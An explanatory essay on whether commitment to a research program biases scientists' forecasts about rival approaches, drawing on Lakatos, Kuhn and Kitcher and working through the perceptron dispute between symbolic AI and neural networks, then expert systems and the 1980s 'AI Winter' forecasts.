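# How commitment to a research program biases scientists' forecasts about competing approaches

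## What commitment to a research program is, and what would show that it biases forecasts

Most scientists work inside a research program, a line of work whose members share a few core assumptions, protect them when results go badly, and revise their other assumptions instead. Over a career, a scientist invests a great deal in a program through training, publications, funding, reputation and stated belief. That investment is their commitment, and scientists committed to the same program form a camp.

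Funders, journalists and governments often ask scientists in one research program how a rival program will fare, because those scientists know the subject. Artificial intelligence is a prominent case, since its researchers have long disagreed about how to build an intelligent machine and now disagree about how dangerous one would be. Commitment to a program may distort these scientists' answers. Anecdotes that fit this suspicion are easy to find, but they are not enough to show that commitment caused the errors, because people tend to join programs they already believe in. A scientist who was wrong about a rival might have been just as wrong with no career at stake.

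### Research programs and paradigms

The vocabulary of research programs comes from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who argued in *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973) that every research program has a "hard core" that its members refuse to give up. In Newtonian physics, the core is the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. A "protective belt" surrounds the core, made up of auxiliary hypotheses about things like the masses of the planets or the way air bends light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that astronomers need both the core and the belt to predict what will appear in the night sky. When a prediction fails, they have to give up something to stay consistent, but the failure doesn't show what, and members of the program change the belt rather than the core.

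When a planet strays from its calculated path, a Newtonian checks the instruments, then the atmosphere, and then perhaps supposes that an unseen planet is pulling on it. In 1846 that last step led astronomers to Neptune, which had been disturbing the orbit of Uranus. Urbain Le Verrier, whose calculations had pointed to Neptune, later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Vulcan did not exist, and Einstein's general relativity, which has a different hard core, explained the oddity instead. Le Verrier's commitment to Newton led him to reason in much the same way both times, though he was right about Neptune and wrong about Vulcan.

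Lakatos called a program progressive if its members keep predicting novel facts and some of those predictions come true. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict a comet's return, which happened after both men had died. In a degenerating program, the novel predictions fail or members only devise explanations for known facts. Scientists tend to move toward the progressive program, but Lakatos set no deadline for abandoning a degenerating one, because it can recover and a young program may need decades to get going. But he called blind commitment "an intellectual crime" and expected scientists who stayed with a degenerating program to keep its record public, including its failed predictions.

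The American historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn used a different word, "paradigm", for the theories, methods, values and model solutions that a scientific community shares. In ordinary periods, scientists solve puzzles within the paradigm and do not test it. Kuhn thought they could make progress only if they were strongly committed to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he saw instilling that commitment as a key part of scientific training. When persistent anomalies accumulate, they cause a crisis, and scientists may then adopt a rival paradigm.

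Before it does, the two sides argue partly at cross-purposes. They disagree about which problems a theory must solve. Many of Newton's contemporaries, for example, rejected a physics that did not explain what causes gravitational attraction. They also use the same words for different things. "Planet" included the sun but not the earth in Ptolemy's astronomy, and the earth but not the sun in Copernicus's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Kuhn later insisted that these differences do not make rival theories impossible to compare. They do make it harder to write a forecasting question that both camps read the same way.

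Kuhn also came close to describing commitment as a forecast. He wrote in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* that resistance to a new paradigm comes from "the assurance that the older paradigm will ultimately solve all its problems". Early converts to a new paradigm are forecasting too, often against most of the evidence, since it has usually solved only a few problems when they adopt it. Kuhn did not regard lifelong resistance as a breach of scientific standards. The physicist Max Planck was gloomier about it, remarking that a new truth wins because its opponents die.

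### Two camps in AI

Symbolic AI builds intelligence from explicit symbols, rules and logic that people write. Geoffrey Hinton, a leading member of the opposing camp, said in WNYC Studios' *How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI* that programmers store facts in something like a cleaned-up, unambiguous English and add rules that the machine uses to infer new facts. The clearest statement of symbolic AI's hard core is the "physical symbol system hypothesis" of Newell and Simon (1975), in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. It holds that a machine which stores and manipulates symbol structures has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligence. The claim of sufficiency is a forecast about symbolic AI itself, that a large enough system of this kind can be organized to be intelligent. The claim of necessity extends the forecast to competing approaches, because it implies that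 any intelligent system will prove on analysis to be a symbol system. Newell and Simon called the hypothesis empirical and accepted that it could be false. But it gives no date, and their symbol systems closely resemble general-purpose computers, so a defender could try to count a successful neural network running on a computer as support for the hypothesis.

Connectionism uses data to train networks of simple units loosely modeled on neurons. A number called a weight sets the strength of each connection between units. The network learns by changing its weights, so nobody has to write down a rule for recognizing a face. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that neurons which fire together strengthen their connection, but researchers soon found that artificial networks needed other procedures for complicated problems, as The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's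 Built* (2023) recounts. Experimenters later trained networks to recognize faces, read and detect simple grammatical structure, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on connectionism. The program survived a well-known critique by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, and under the names "neural networks" and "deep learning" it now underlies the leading AI systems. Old predictions about what such networks could never do can therefore be checked against results.

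### Overrating, underrating and misreading

Commitment could lead a scientist into three errors. The first is to overrate one's own program, as Le Verrier did with Vulcan. The second is to underrate a rival. In the 1920s and 1930s most geologists dismissed Alfred Wegener's theory that continents drift, but in 1975 Newell and Simon cited plate tectonics, which also holds that continents move, as a theory that had gained acceptance in the past decade. The third is to misread what the rival camp believes and so predict the failure of something nobody has proposed. Kuhn gives the example of people who called Copernicus mad for saying that the earth moved, when part of what they meant by "earth" was something that stays still.

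Comparing forecasts with outcomes reveals overrating and underrating, but not misreading. To detect misreading, an investigator has to ask one camp what the other believes and then check the answer with the other camp.

A forecast can be wrong without being biased. Geologists had apparently rigorous calculations showing that no available force could move a continent, and an impartial judge might have sided with them. A forecast can also be biased for reasons other than commitment to a program. Suppose a researcher gives milestones in their own program an average probability of 70%, and 40% of them are reached, but gives milestones in the rival program an average of 20%, and 50% are reached. The forecasts are 30 points too high for the researcher's own program and 30 points too low for the rival, which is what one would expect from commitment. A colleague whose forecasts are 30 points too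 high for both programs is showing general optimism instead.

### Working on a program without expecting it to win

A scientist can join a research program without predicting that it will succeed. Philosophers distinguish believing a theory from pursuing it, and a scientist may pursue a theory that is unlikely to succeed because someone should. The best-known argument that someone should pursue such theories is in Philip Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990).

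Kitcher imagines the chemists of 1787 weighing the old phlogiston theory of combustion against Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry. In the morning, the evidence favors phlogiston by 0.51 to 0.49. At noon, an experiment reverses the figures, and every rational chemist switches to Lavoisier's theory. Each chemist has followed the evidence, but the community has acted foolishly, because with the evidence so close, some chemists should have kept working on each theory.

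The algebra is simplest for two methods of solving one problem. Let N scientists be available, and let the chance that method i succeeds with n people working on it be pᵢ(1 − e^(−kn)). Here pᵢ is the method's chance of success with unlimited workers, and k measures how quickly it responds to effort. Kitcher assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed. The community's chance of an answer is then highest when

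n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

people work on method 1, and method 2 should get some workers whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. To put illustrative numbers on it, take 100 scientists, k = 0.1, and methods with p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.3. If everyone chooses the better method, the community succeeds 60% of the time. If 53 choose it and 47 choose the worse one, the figure is 89%.

Selfish motives can produce nearly the same split. If whoever solves the problem wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance at it, a scientist gains by leaving a crowded method for one with fewer people. In the example, about two thirds of the scientists end up using the better method, and the community's chance of success is less than a percentage point below its maximum. Kitcher allows that loyalty and personal investment may help in a similar way.

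For rival theories, dividing the workforce is better when p·u₂ > (q₁ − q₂)·u₁. Here q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that each theory is true, u₁ is the value of everyone having worked on the true theory from the start, u₂ is the smaller value of settling the matter after a split, and p is the chance that a true theory with enough workers overcomes its problems. If q₁ is 0.51 and q₂ is 0.49, the right-hand side is only 2% of u₁, so the condition is easily met.

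These models are idealized, as Kitcher says, because they assume everyone knows the probabilities. Even under this assumption, a large community can get stuck on one approach when another method needs a critical mass of workers, since a scientist who switches alone achieves nothing. The exception is when a laboratory director switches and takes the students along. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, adds that institutions inside and outside science spread people across methods, so the result need not depend on an invisible hand.

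If this is even roughly right, nobody can infer a scientist's forecast from a list of their publications. A scientist may privately give the weaker program a one-in-five chance of success and still be right to keep working on it. The University of Toronto's *In his words* (2024) reports that Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, advised people not to give up a belief until they understand why it is wrong. That is reasonable advice about what to work on, and it helps keep unpopular programs alive. But it is a poor rule for stating probabilities, because a rival's run of successes should lower one's confidence well before one understands why the rival is succeeding.

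### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about one in ten of the events given 10% should happen. Checking calibration takes many forecasts, but the Brier score can be calculated for a single one. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who gives an event 10% scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if it happens and 0.01 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

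Scientists get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. One who gives a rival approach a 10% chance can expect to score 0.09 by saying so, and a worse 0.10 by declaring it impossible. Squaring removes the sign of the error, so an investigator who wants to tell overrating from underrating must also look at the plain difference between forecast and outcome. A single score of 0.81, which a 10% forecast gets when the event happens, is weak evidence of bias, because events with a 10% chance do sometimes happen. Ten misses by members of one camp on the same question are not independent, because the members probably shared the assumption that misled them.

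### What a demonstration of bias needs

To show that commitment biases forecasts, an investigator needs a dated forecast in terms both camps accept, and a known outcome. The investigator also needs a measure of commitment separate from the forecast, such as years of training or share of publications, because sorting people into camps by their optimism would guarantee a link between commitment and optimism. Finally, the investigator must compare committed scientists with less committed people who know about as much, since outsiders may make errors simply because they know less.

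The hardest requirement is to rule out the selection effect, in which people choose a program because of beliefs they already hold. If everyone who doubts neural networks goes into symbolic AI, that camp will underrate neural networks, and may turn out to be badly wrong, even if no member's judgment changed after joining. An investigator could record people's beliefs before they choose a program and ask again years later, or study people who joined a camp for unrelated reasons, like the students in Kitcher's model who move because their director does. An experimenter can also assign people to a position at random, though an afternoon's assignment is a poor substitute for a career. Comparing how both camps react to the same new result is easier but less conclusive, because people who start from different beliefs can reasonably interpret it differently.

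No available kind of evidence meets all these requirements. Experiments deal best with selection but rarely involve a real forecast. Scored forecasts can be compared with real outcomes, but the records seldom show which research program each forecaster was committed to. Any case for bias therefore has to combine the two kinds of evidence by inference.

| Kind of evidence | Dated forecast and known outcome | Commitment and a comparison group | Selection effect |
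|---|---|---|---|
| Archival cases from AI | Often both, but people remember the striking errors | Commitment is usually plain; equally informed neutrals are scarce | Rarely separable |
| Studies of whole scientific communities | Outcome known; most record who adopted an idea, not what anyone predicted | Age, publications and professional ties, across many scientists | Separable in part, when an outside event changes a field |
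| Experiments | Usually judgments of evidence, with no later outcome | Investigators can measure or assign a position | Random assignment can remove it |
| Scored forecasts | Both | Good comparison groups; commitment seldom recorded | Usually left open |
| Surveys of AI researchers | Dated forecasts, many still unresolved | Investigators can ask about camp and compare answers | Left open unless they question the same people repeatedly |

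## The perceptron dispute: symbolic AI and neural networks, 1958 to 1988

In July 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt and the US Office of Naval Research held a press conference in Washington to announce the perceptron, a neural network that learned to sort images. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such machines could not do. For more than a decade afterwards, most AI researchers wrongly treated neural networks as a dead end.

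Minsky and Papert belonged to the symbolic camp and wanted to stop funding for perceptrons, so the episode looks like a clear case of commitment distorting scientists' judgment of a rival. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) is a detailed history that draws on interviews with Minsky, several early neural-network researchers and two former officials of the Office of Naval Research. Rosenblatt had died in 1971, so his side comes from his writings and his colleagues.

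### How a perceptron computes and learns

A perceptron has three kinds of units. Sensory units respond to light on a small grid called the "retina". Each association unit receives signals from some of the sensory units over fixed connections, which Rosenblatt usually wired at random. Response units give the answer, and only the weights on the connections leading into them can change. The Mark 1, a room-sized machine that Rosenblatt's group built at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, had 400 sensory units and 512 adjustable weights. A small motor set each weight by turning a variable resistor.

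A response unit adds up its incoming signals, each multiplied by a weight, and compares the sum with a threshold:

output o = 1 if Σ wᵢvᵢ ≥ θ, otherwise o = 0

Here vᵢ is the signal from unit i, wᵢ is the weight on its connection and θ is the threshold. To train the unit, someone shows the machine an example, compares its output with the correct answer t, and changes each weight by

Δwᵢ = η(t − o)vᵢ

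where η, a number between 0 and 1, sets the size of the step. A correct answer changes nothing. If the unit stayed off when it should have fired, the weights on its active inputs go up, and if it fired when it should have stayed off, they go down.

Suppose a unit with two inputs and a threshold of 1.5 has to learn AND, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1. Start both weights at 0 and let η be 0.5. When both inputs are 1, the sum is 0 and the unit wrongly stays off, so each weight rises to 0.5. The next time, the sum is 1, which is still too low, and each weight rises to 1. Now the sum is 2 when both inputs are 1 and at most 1 otherwise, so the unit is right in every case. By Rosenblatt's convergence theorem, if any setting of the weights solves a task, the procedure finds one that does after a finite number of steps.

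For some tasks no such setting exists. Exclusive or (XOR) is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1, and a single unit could compute it only by meeting four conditions:

- for inputs (0, 0), 0 < θ
- for inputs (1, 0), w₁ ≥ θ
- for inputs (0, 1), w₂ ≥ θ
- for inputs (1, 1), w₁ + w₂ < θ

Adding the conditions for (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Because θ is positive, w₁ + w₂ must be larger than θ, which contradicts the condition for (1, 1).

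Adding one unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This "hidden" unit fires only when both inputs are 1, and it sends a signal with weight −2 to the output unit. The output unit also receives both inputs directly, each with weight 1, and has a threshold of 0.5. With one active input, the sum is 1, so the output unit fires. With two, the sum is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so it stays off.

Choosing these weights by hand is easy, but nobody in the 1960s had a reliable way for a network to learn them. Rosenblatt's rule can adjust a unit only if the trainer knows what that unit should do, and the trainer knows this for the output unit but not for hidden units.

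### What Minsky and Papert proved, and what they guessed

Researchers already knew that single-layer networks cannot compute XOR when *Perceptrons* was published, although many people remember the book as the proof that neural networks cannot compute it. J. K. Hawkins used XOR to illustrate the limitation in a 1961 review. He added that networks with more layers could compute any function, but that nobody had found out how to train the middle ones. Rosenblatt's machine could compute XOR if it had an association unit wired to both inputs, because that unit can do the hidden unit's job.

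Minsky and Papert asked what happens to such remedies as the retina grows. They defined the order of a perceptron as the largest number of retina points that feed any one association unit. They thought perceptrons were interesting because, if the order stays small, the machine classifies the whole image by combining local observations. Parity is the problem of deciding whether the number of active points is odd or even, and XOR is the two-point case. They proved that parity requires at least one association unit to receive input from every point on the retina, so the order cannot stay small as the retina grows.

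They proved a similar result for connectedness, which is whether a figure is all in one piece. The necessary order grows without limit as the retina grows. On a retina of 100 by 100 points, some association units need input from many hundreds of points.

A simpler version of the proof confines each association unit to a small circle of the retina. It uses four long figures that differ only at their left and right ends, which are too far apart for one circle to cover both. Changing either end alone joins a broken figure into one piece, but changing both leaves it broken. To classify the single changes correctly, the response unit must receive a larger total from each end when that end changes. When both ends change, both totals rise, so the unit wrongly classifies the broken figure as connected, which is the same contradiction as in XOR.

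None of these proofs covers a network with several layers of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert gave such networks only a few sentences. They saw no reason to suppose that the perceptron's virtues would carry over to many layers, and they called it an important research problem to confirm or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They allowed that someone might discover a powerful convergence theorem for these networks. They attached no probability or date to their judgement and did not define "sterile".

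David Block, a mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, looked at the same evidence and made the opposite forecast. In a 1970 review of Minsky and Papert's book, he wrote that the capabilities of perceptrons were "still mostly unexplored". He also accused Minsky and Papert of mistaking the single-layer machine, which the program's members had studied as "a temporary handhold", for "the final structure". On parity, he pointed out that people cannot tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots, so a model of human perception need not be able to either. The charge that they misread the program is only partly fair, since Minsky and Papert knew about multilayer networks and gave an opinion on them. But after years of studying the single-layer machine, they wrote only a paragraph about the multilayer networks that Block's camp wanted to build.

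### Backpropagation and the 1988 edition

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a way to train hidden units, which they called backpropagation. They replaced the all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth S-shaped curve, so that a small change in a weight makes a small change in the output. The network can then calculate which way to move each weight to reduce the error. With the simplest version of the curve, the error signal for an output unit k is

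δₖ = oₖ(1 − oₖ)(tₖ − oₖ)

and the signal for a hidden unit j is

δⱼ = oⱼ(1 − oⱼ) Σₖ δₖwₖⱼ

where wₖⱼ is the weight from hidden unit j to output unit k. A hidden unit therefore gets a share of the blame for each output error in proportion to the weight through which it contributed. Each weight then changes by η times the error signal of the unit it leads into, times the activity of the unit it comes from.

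Backpropagation has no guarantee like Rosenblatt's, because a network can settle on weights that no small change improves, even though better weights exist. Rumelhart and his colleagues reported that this rarely mattered in practice. They said their method found solutions "in virtually every case" and that Minsky and Papert's pessimism had been misplaced.

Minsky and Papert replied in a new edition of their book in 1988 that they saw "little clear-cut change in the conceptual basis of the field". They argued that backpropagation was a form of hill-climbing, which improves a solution by small steps, and that such methods perform worse as problems get larger. They cited a network that had needed 45,200 training presentations to learn parity for only four inputs, and asked whether that was a good result or a bad one. They also predicted that multilayer networks would do no better than perceptrons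 at recognizing connectedness.

They were right that nobody had proved much about which problems backpropagation could solve, but their forecast about larger problems was wrong. In 2012 a network with about 60 million weights, trained by backpropagation, won the main annual contest in image recognition with an error rate of about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up.

The 1969 judgment is harder to assess because its wording is ambiguous. Backpropagation refuted it within 17 years if "sterile" meant that nobody would find a useful way to train many layers, but not if it meant that nobody would find a theorem as clean as Rosenblatt's. In *The problem with perceptrons*, an interview recorded in January 2011, Minsky called it a "false rumor" that a different way of training had overcome the limits. He said that a network without internal loops could not learn to count the objects in a picture.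 That claim is too strong for a picture of fixed size, since a network with enough hidden units can compute any yes-or-no function of its inputs, as Hawkins had noted 50 years earlier. It is still fair to ask how the resources required grow with the size of the picture. But Minsky was defending the theorems, which few people disputed, rather than the guess about where research would lead.

### The forecasts side by side

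The neural-network camp also made bold forecasts. The New York Times reported that the navy expected the perceptron to lead to a machine that would walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. The newspaper attributed a shorter list to Rosenblatt, who said that later perceptrons would recognize people and call out their names, and that handling printed pages, handwriting and spoken commands was within reach. He said that one more step, a difficult one, would allow a perceptron to translate speech instantly into another language.

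Rosenblatt demonstrated something much simpler that day, a simulated perceptron that learned to tell squares on the left of a field from squares on the right. It classified 97 out of 100 correctly. It grouped images by how much they overlapped on the retina, so it could not have told triangles from squares if both had appeared in random places.

Rosenblatt was sometimes more cautious. In a 1960 answer reprinted in Dobson and Mosteirin's *perceptron* (2025), he said he could not yet tell whether there was a better way of learning than the human one. His 1962 book lists fifteen unsolved problems, including how to train the earlier layers of a network and how to separate a figure from its background.

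On the symbolic side, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who later proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis, published a forecast in 1958 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. They also predicted that a computer would write music that critics found to have considerable aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. In 1965 Simon added that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 1985, symbolic AI's main commercial product was the expert system, which handled one narrow task.

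| Forecast | Whose approach | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenblatt, 1958: perceptrons will recognize people, read handwriting and translate speech | His own | None | Multilayer networks were reading handwritten postal codes by 1989, and recognized faces and translated speech well in the 2010s |
| Simon and Newell, 1958: a computer will be chess champion and prove an important new theorem | Their own | 1968 | A program settled a long-open problem in algebra in 1996, and a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997 |
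| Simon, 1965: machines will be able to do any work a man can do | His own | 1985 | Not achieved by the deadline |
| Minsky and Papert, 1969: extending perceptrons to many layers is sterile | A rival's | None | Backpropagation trained multilayer networks in 1986 |
| Minsky and Papert, 1988: methods like backpropagation deteriorate on larger problems | A rival's | None | Very large networks trained this way led image recognition from 2012 and now underlie the leading AI systems |

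All five forecasts err in the direction we would expect from commitment to a research program, if Rosenblatt's counts as premature. But the table is not enough to test for bias, which requires comparing a person's forecasts for their own program with the same person's forecasts for a rival. Simon and Newell's entries concern only their own approach, and Minsky and Papert's only the other camp's, so Simon and Newell may simply have been optimistic about computers.

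A 1970 article in Life magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years, but he denied having said it. If the quotation is accurate, then together with the "sterile" judgment it would show confidence in symbolic AI and pessimism about neural networks.

### The official history

According to Olazaran, researchers repeated a standard account for years in which Rosenblatt made exaggerated claims, Minsky and Papert proved that neural networks could not work, and funders and scientists sensibly moved to symbolic AI. But the proofs apply only to single-layer machines, so they do not establish that neural networks in general could not work. The dates also fit the account poorly. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University had turned to other work by the mid-1960s, and a group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out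 of money for neural networks in 1966, three years before Minsky and Papert's book came out. However, many of Minsky's objections had been well known since the late 1950s, so they may have done harm before he and Papert published them in full.

In a 1996 article, Olazaran argued that this "official" interpretation arose because it helped to legitimize symbolic AI, its system for allocating resources, and its structure of authority. As one example, he cited Newell and Simon's 1975 lecture on the physical symbol system hypothesis, in which they treated "the absence of specific competing hypotheses" about how intelligence might work as evidence for their own. That absence was weak evidence if competitors were missing partly because they had lost funding.

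Olazaran's interviews and documents are more useful than his theory of how disputes end. Like other sociologists of science at the time, he held that one side comes to be technically superior as a result of how a controversy is settled, so its superiority can't have caused the settlement. Anyone who starts from that premise will find power and rhetoric behind every outcome, whatever the evidence. But the people he interviewed repeatedly told him they left the field because they could not get multilayer networks to learn.

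Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, admitted to "some hostility in the energy behind the research" he did with Minsky. He said they were driven partly by seeing money and effort go into misleading attempts to find practical uses for neural networks, but mostly by other concerns, such as a wish for more rigor in AI. He also wrote that more than half of their book reports surprising things that perceptrons can do, and that AI researchers looking for one universal mechanism had wrongly taken it as proof that neural networks were universally bad.

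Minsky had given a different account in 1981, when he told the writer Jeremy Bernstein that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before 1969, "but our book put a stop to those". The book still looked like a victory then, but by 1988 Minsky and Papert had good reason to stress how little they had claimed, so neither recollection is a reliable guide to what they believed in 1969.

Large sums were at stake. Marvin Denicoff, a navy official, told Olazaran that his office could offer $40,000 or $50,000 when the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. ARPA supplied about 75% of American funding for AI between 1964 and 1974, mostly for symbolic research. A Cornell colleague recalled that Rosenblatt had once had hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in grants, and blamed their loss on a rule in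 the 1970 defense budget that tied military money to military needs. Denicoff, though, was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before *Perceptrons* appeared. When interest in neural networks revived, a DARPA study proposed spending $390 million on them over eight years, and the agency approved $33 million over 28 months.

### Other explanations for the pessimism

Apart from commitment to symbolic AI, the best explanation for pessimism about neural networks in 1969 is that nobody could train multilayer ones. Widrow told Olazaran that his group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded", and then found that the same mathematics worked very well for antennas. Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute made little progress on the problem, and his group went on to build a robot with symbolic methods. These researchers are the closest this case has to a comparison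 group, because they had invested in neural networks and had good reason to want them to work. Their retreat suggests that someone with no stake in symbolic AI could also have been pessimistic.

It does not fully explain the word "sterile". Nilsson thought his group had gone about as far as it could, yet he expected neural networks to be useful one day. The missing idea was also closer than it seemed. Control engineers were using methods somewhat like backpropagation in the 1960s, and Paul Werbos worked out an equivalent in the 1970s. He met resistance when he proposed it for neural networks. Terrence Sejnowski, who built one of the first important applications of backpropagation, said that switching from a threshold to a smooth curve looks like a very small change but makes an enormous mathematical difference. Although Minsky and Papert could hardly have known that in 1969, they could have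 recognized that a few years of failure by a few small groups was weak evidence about a whole class of machines.

Slow computers explain part of the delay. Sejnowski estimated in 1987 that the cost of computing had fallen tenfold every five years for 35 years. At that rate, the same money bought about 2,500 times as much computing in 1986 as in 1969. His network NETtalk, which learned to pronounce English text, had more than 18,000 weights, compared with 512 in the room-sized Mark 1.

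Computers were too slow for useful multilayer networks, but a small demonstration needed little computing and would have cast doubt on the intuitive judgment. Minsky told Olazaran that in the 1960s a method counted as efficient if it learned in a few thousand trials. Papert complained that a network trained by backpropagation had taken 2,232 trials to learn XOR, but by Minsky's standard that would have been efficient in 1969.

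The remaining explanation, that Rosenblatt's camp lost its colleagues' trust by promising too much, may well account for some of the hostility he met, but it cannot explain why the two programs fared differently. Rosenblatt complained that the newspapers had covered the perceptron like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", but he had himself written in 1959 that it was capable of original ideas. Simon and Newell, however, had made equally grand promises and set a deadline for them. After they missed it in 1968, ARPA continued to fund symbolic AI.

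### What one famous case can show

People know about this dispute because neural networks later regained favor. Many other research programs that experts dismissed never recovered, and people rarely cite those dismissals as examples of good judgment. For example, analog computers lost out to digital ones at about the same time as neural networks lost out to symbolic AI, and few people now fault the engineers who abandoned them. A list of famous errors will therefore make skeptical experts look worse than they are.

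Minsky and Papert's judgment that multilayer networks were sterile is weak evidence of bias. Suppose that, after the failures of the 1960s, an expert biased by commitment had an 80% chance of making that judgment, and an equally well-informed neutral expert had a 60% chance. The judgment would then raise the probability of bias from 50% to only 57%. The later success of neural networks does not raise it further, because neither expert could have foreseen it. Many other people agreed with Minsky and Papert, but this does not help settle the question, since many of them were relying on the pair's book.

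The selection effect is also hard to rule out. Minsky had built an early neural-network simulator, and both he and Papert had worked on neural networks before studying the limits of perceptrons. Charles Rosen, who led the Stanford Research Institute group, suspected that Minsky resented Rosenblatt's fame in a field Minsky had abandoned for lack of success. If that is right, Minsky's doubts about neural networks came before most of his investment in symbolic AI and may have caused it. He could also change his mind about the rival program when shown a proof. He recalled that he at first disbelieved Rosenblatt's convergence claim but came to accept that it was mathematically correct.

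The case shows that scientists can know a rival approach well and still misjudge its future. Few people understood perceptrons better than Minsky and Papert, and their theorems still stand. They erred in the one part of their argument that rested on intuition, and readers gave that part much of the authority of the proofs. Someone who asks a scientist about a rival program should therefore find out which answers are results and which are guesses, and ask for a date and a probability for each guess.

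## Expert systems, Cyc and the turn to statistical methods

Symbolic AI boomed commercially in the early 1980s, when companies rushed to buy expert systems, but it lost much of that business by the end of the decade. During the same years, researchers at IBM and elsewhere were replacing handwritten rules with statistics, first in speech recognition and then in translation. Forecasts from this period are often easier to check than those about perceptrons because several included a date, an estimate of labor or a criterion for failure.

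### How an expert system reasons

An expert system has a collection of if-then rules, which its builders gather from specialists, and a separate program that links the rules. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues built at Stanford University in the 1970s, used about 500 rules to identify the bacteria causing a serious infection and recommend antibiotics.

MYCIN worked backward from a possible answer. To test whether an organism was *Bacteroides*, it looked for rules with that conclusion. One such rule assigned a certainty of 0.6 to *Bacteroides* if the organism was gram-negative (it does not hold a standard purple dye), rod-shaped and anaerobic (it grows without oxygen). MYCIN prompted the doctor for the dye result and the shape. If the doctor did not know whether the organism was anaerobic, MYCIN looked for other rules that could determine this, and those could lead to further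 rules.

Suppose this search made MYCIN 0.8 certain that the organism was anaerobic. It multiplied the certainty of the weakest condition by the certainty of the rule, which gives 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Another rule assigned 0.7 to *Bacteroides* for some infections that probably entered through the gut. If both rules applied, MYCIN combined them as

0.48 + 0.7 × (1 − 0.48) = 0.84

Specialists supplied these numbers from judgment rather than from counts of patients. The method still worked well within its subject. In a 1979 test on ten cases of meningitis, outside specialists rated 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% of those made by five Stanford faculty members.

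Expert systems could not handle questions outside their subject. Douglas Lenat, in *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, gives the example of MYCIN being asked about a broken bicycle and diagnosing a type of meningitis. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a later paper from Lenat's project, lists "Inanimate objects don't get diseases" among the facts that people use without noticing and expert systems lack.

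The best-known commercial success was XCON, originally called R1, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built for the Digital Equipment Corporation. It checked customers' orders and worked out how to fit the computer parts together. Digital estimated that XCON saved it tens of millions of dollars a year. But by 1987 the system had about 6,200 rules, and Digital had to change roughly half of them every year.

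### The Fifth Generation and the 1984 panel

In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers based on logic. The plan included a translation system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford pioneer of expert systems, and the writer Pamela McCorduck told American readers in *The Fifth Generation* (1983) that the world's next computers would come from Japan and would be intelligent. They wanted the United States to respond with a national effort. Feigenbaum had also helped found two companies that sold the technology, so he had money as well as a reputation at stake.

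When the project ended in 1992, it had produced parallel computers and logic programming software, but not the translation system or machines that people would call intelligent. Market researchers had projected annual AI sales in the billions of dollars. Those projections are weak evidence about scientists' judgment, since the people selling them had no research program to defend.

Some AI researchers were worried well before the collapse. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a panel at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Drew McDermott of Yale University opened by describing a worst case five years ahead, in which the US military's Strategic Computing program and Japan's Fifth Generation failed, every startup went under, and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects to escape the backlash. Some people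 were already calling this an "AI Winter". McDermott did not think it very likely, "nor even a milder version of it".

Roger Schank, also of Yale, said that doomsday was coming. He said large companies were setting up AI groups with people who had little training in AI. When the groups disappointed them, company presidents would complain to senior officials at the Defense Department, and research money would dry up. John McDermott, the builder of XCON, replied that disappointed customers would simply become better informed. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected some companies to fail but government funding to continue and probably grow. When an audience member reminded him that DARPA had sharply cut speech research in the 1970s, Ohlander put the chances of that kind of thing happening again at "nil". B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University expected an "AI dusk", in which the bubble would shrink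 without bursting.

Schank's forecast was the closest. The market for computers designed specially for AI collapsed in 1987, and that year a new head of DARPA's computing office began to cut AI funding. By the end of the decade, DARPA had abandoned its autonomous vehicle and many of the startups had closed. Expert systems survived as ordinary business software, so Chandrasekaran was right about the technology but too hopeful about the industry. Drew McDermott had described these events quite accurately but thought them unlikely.

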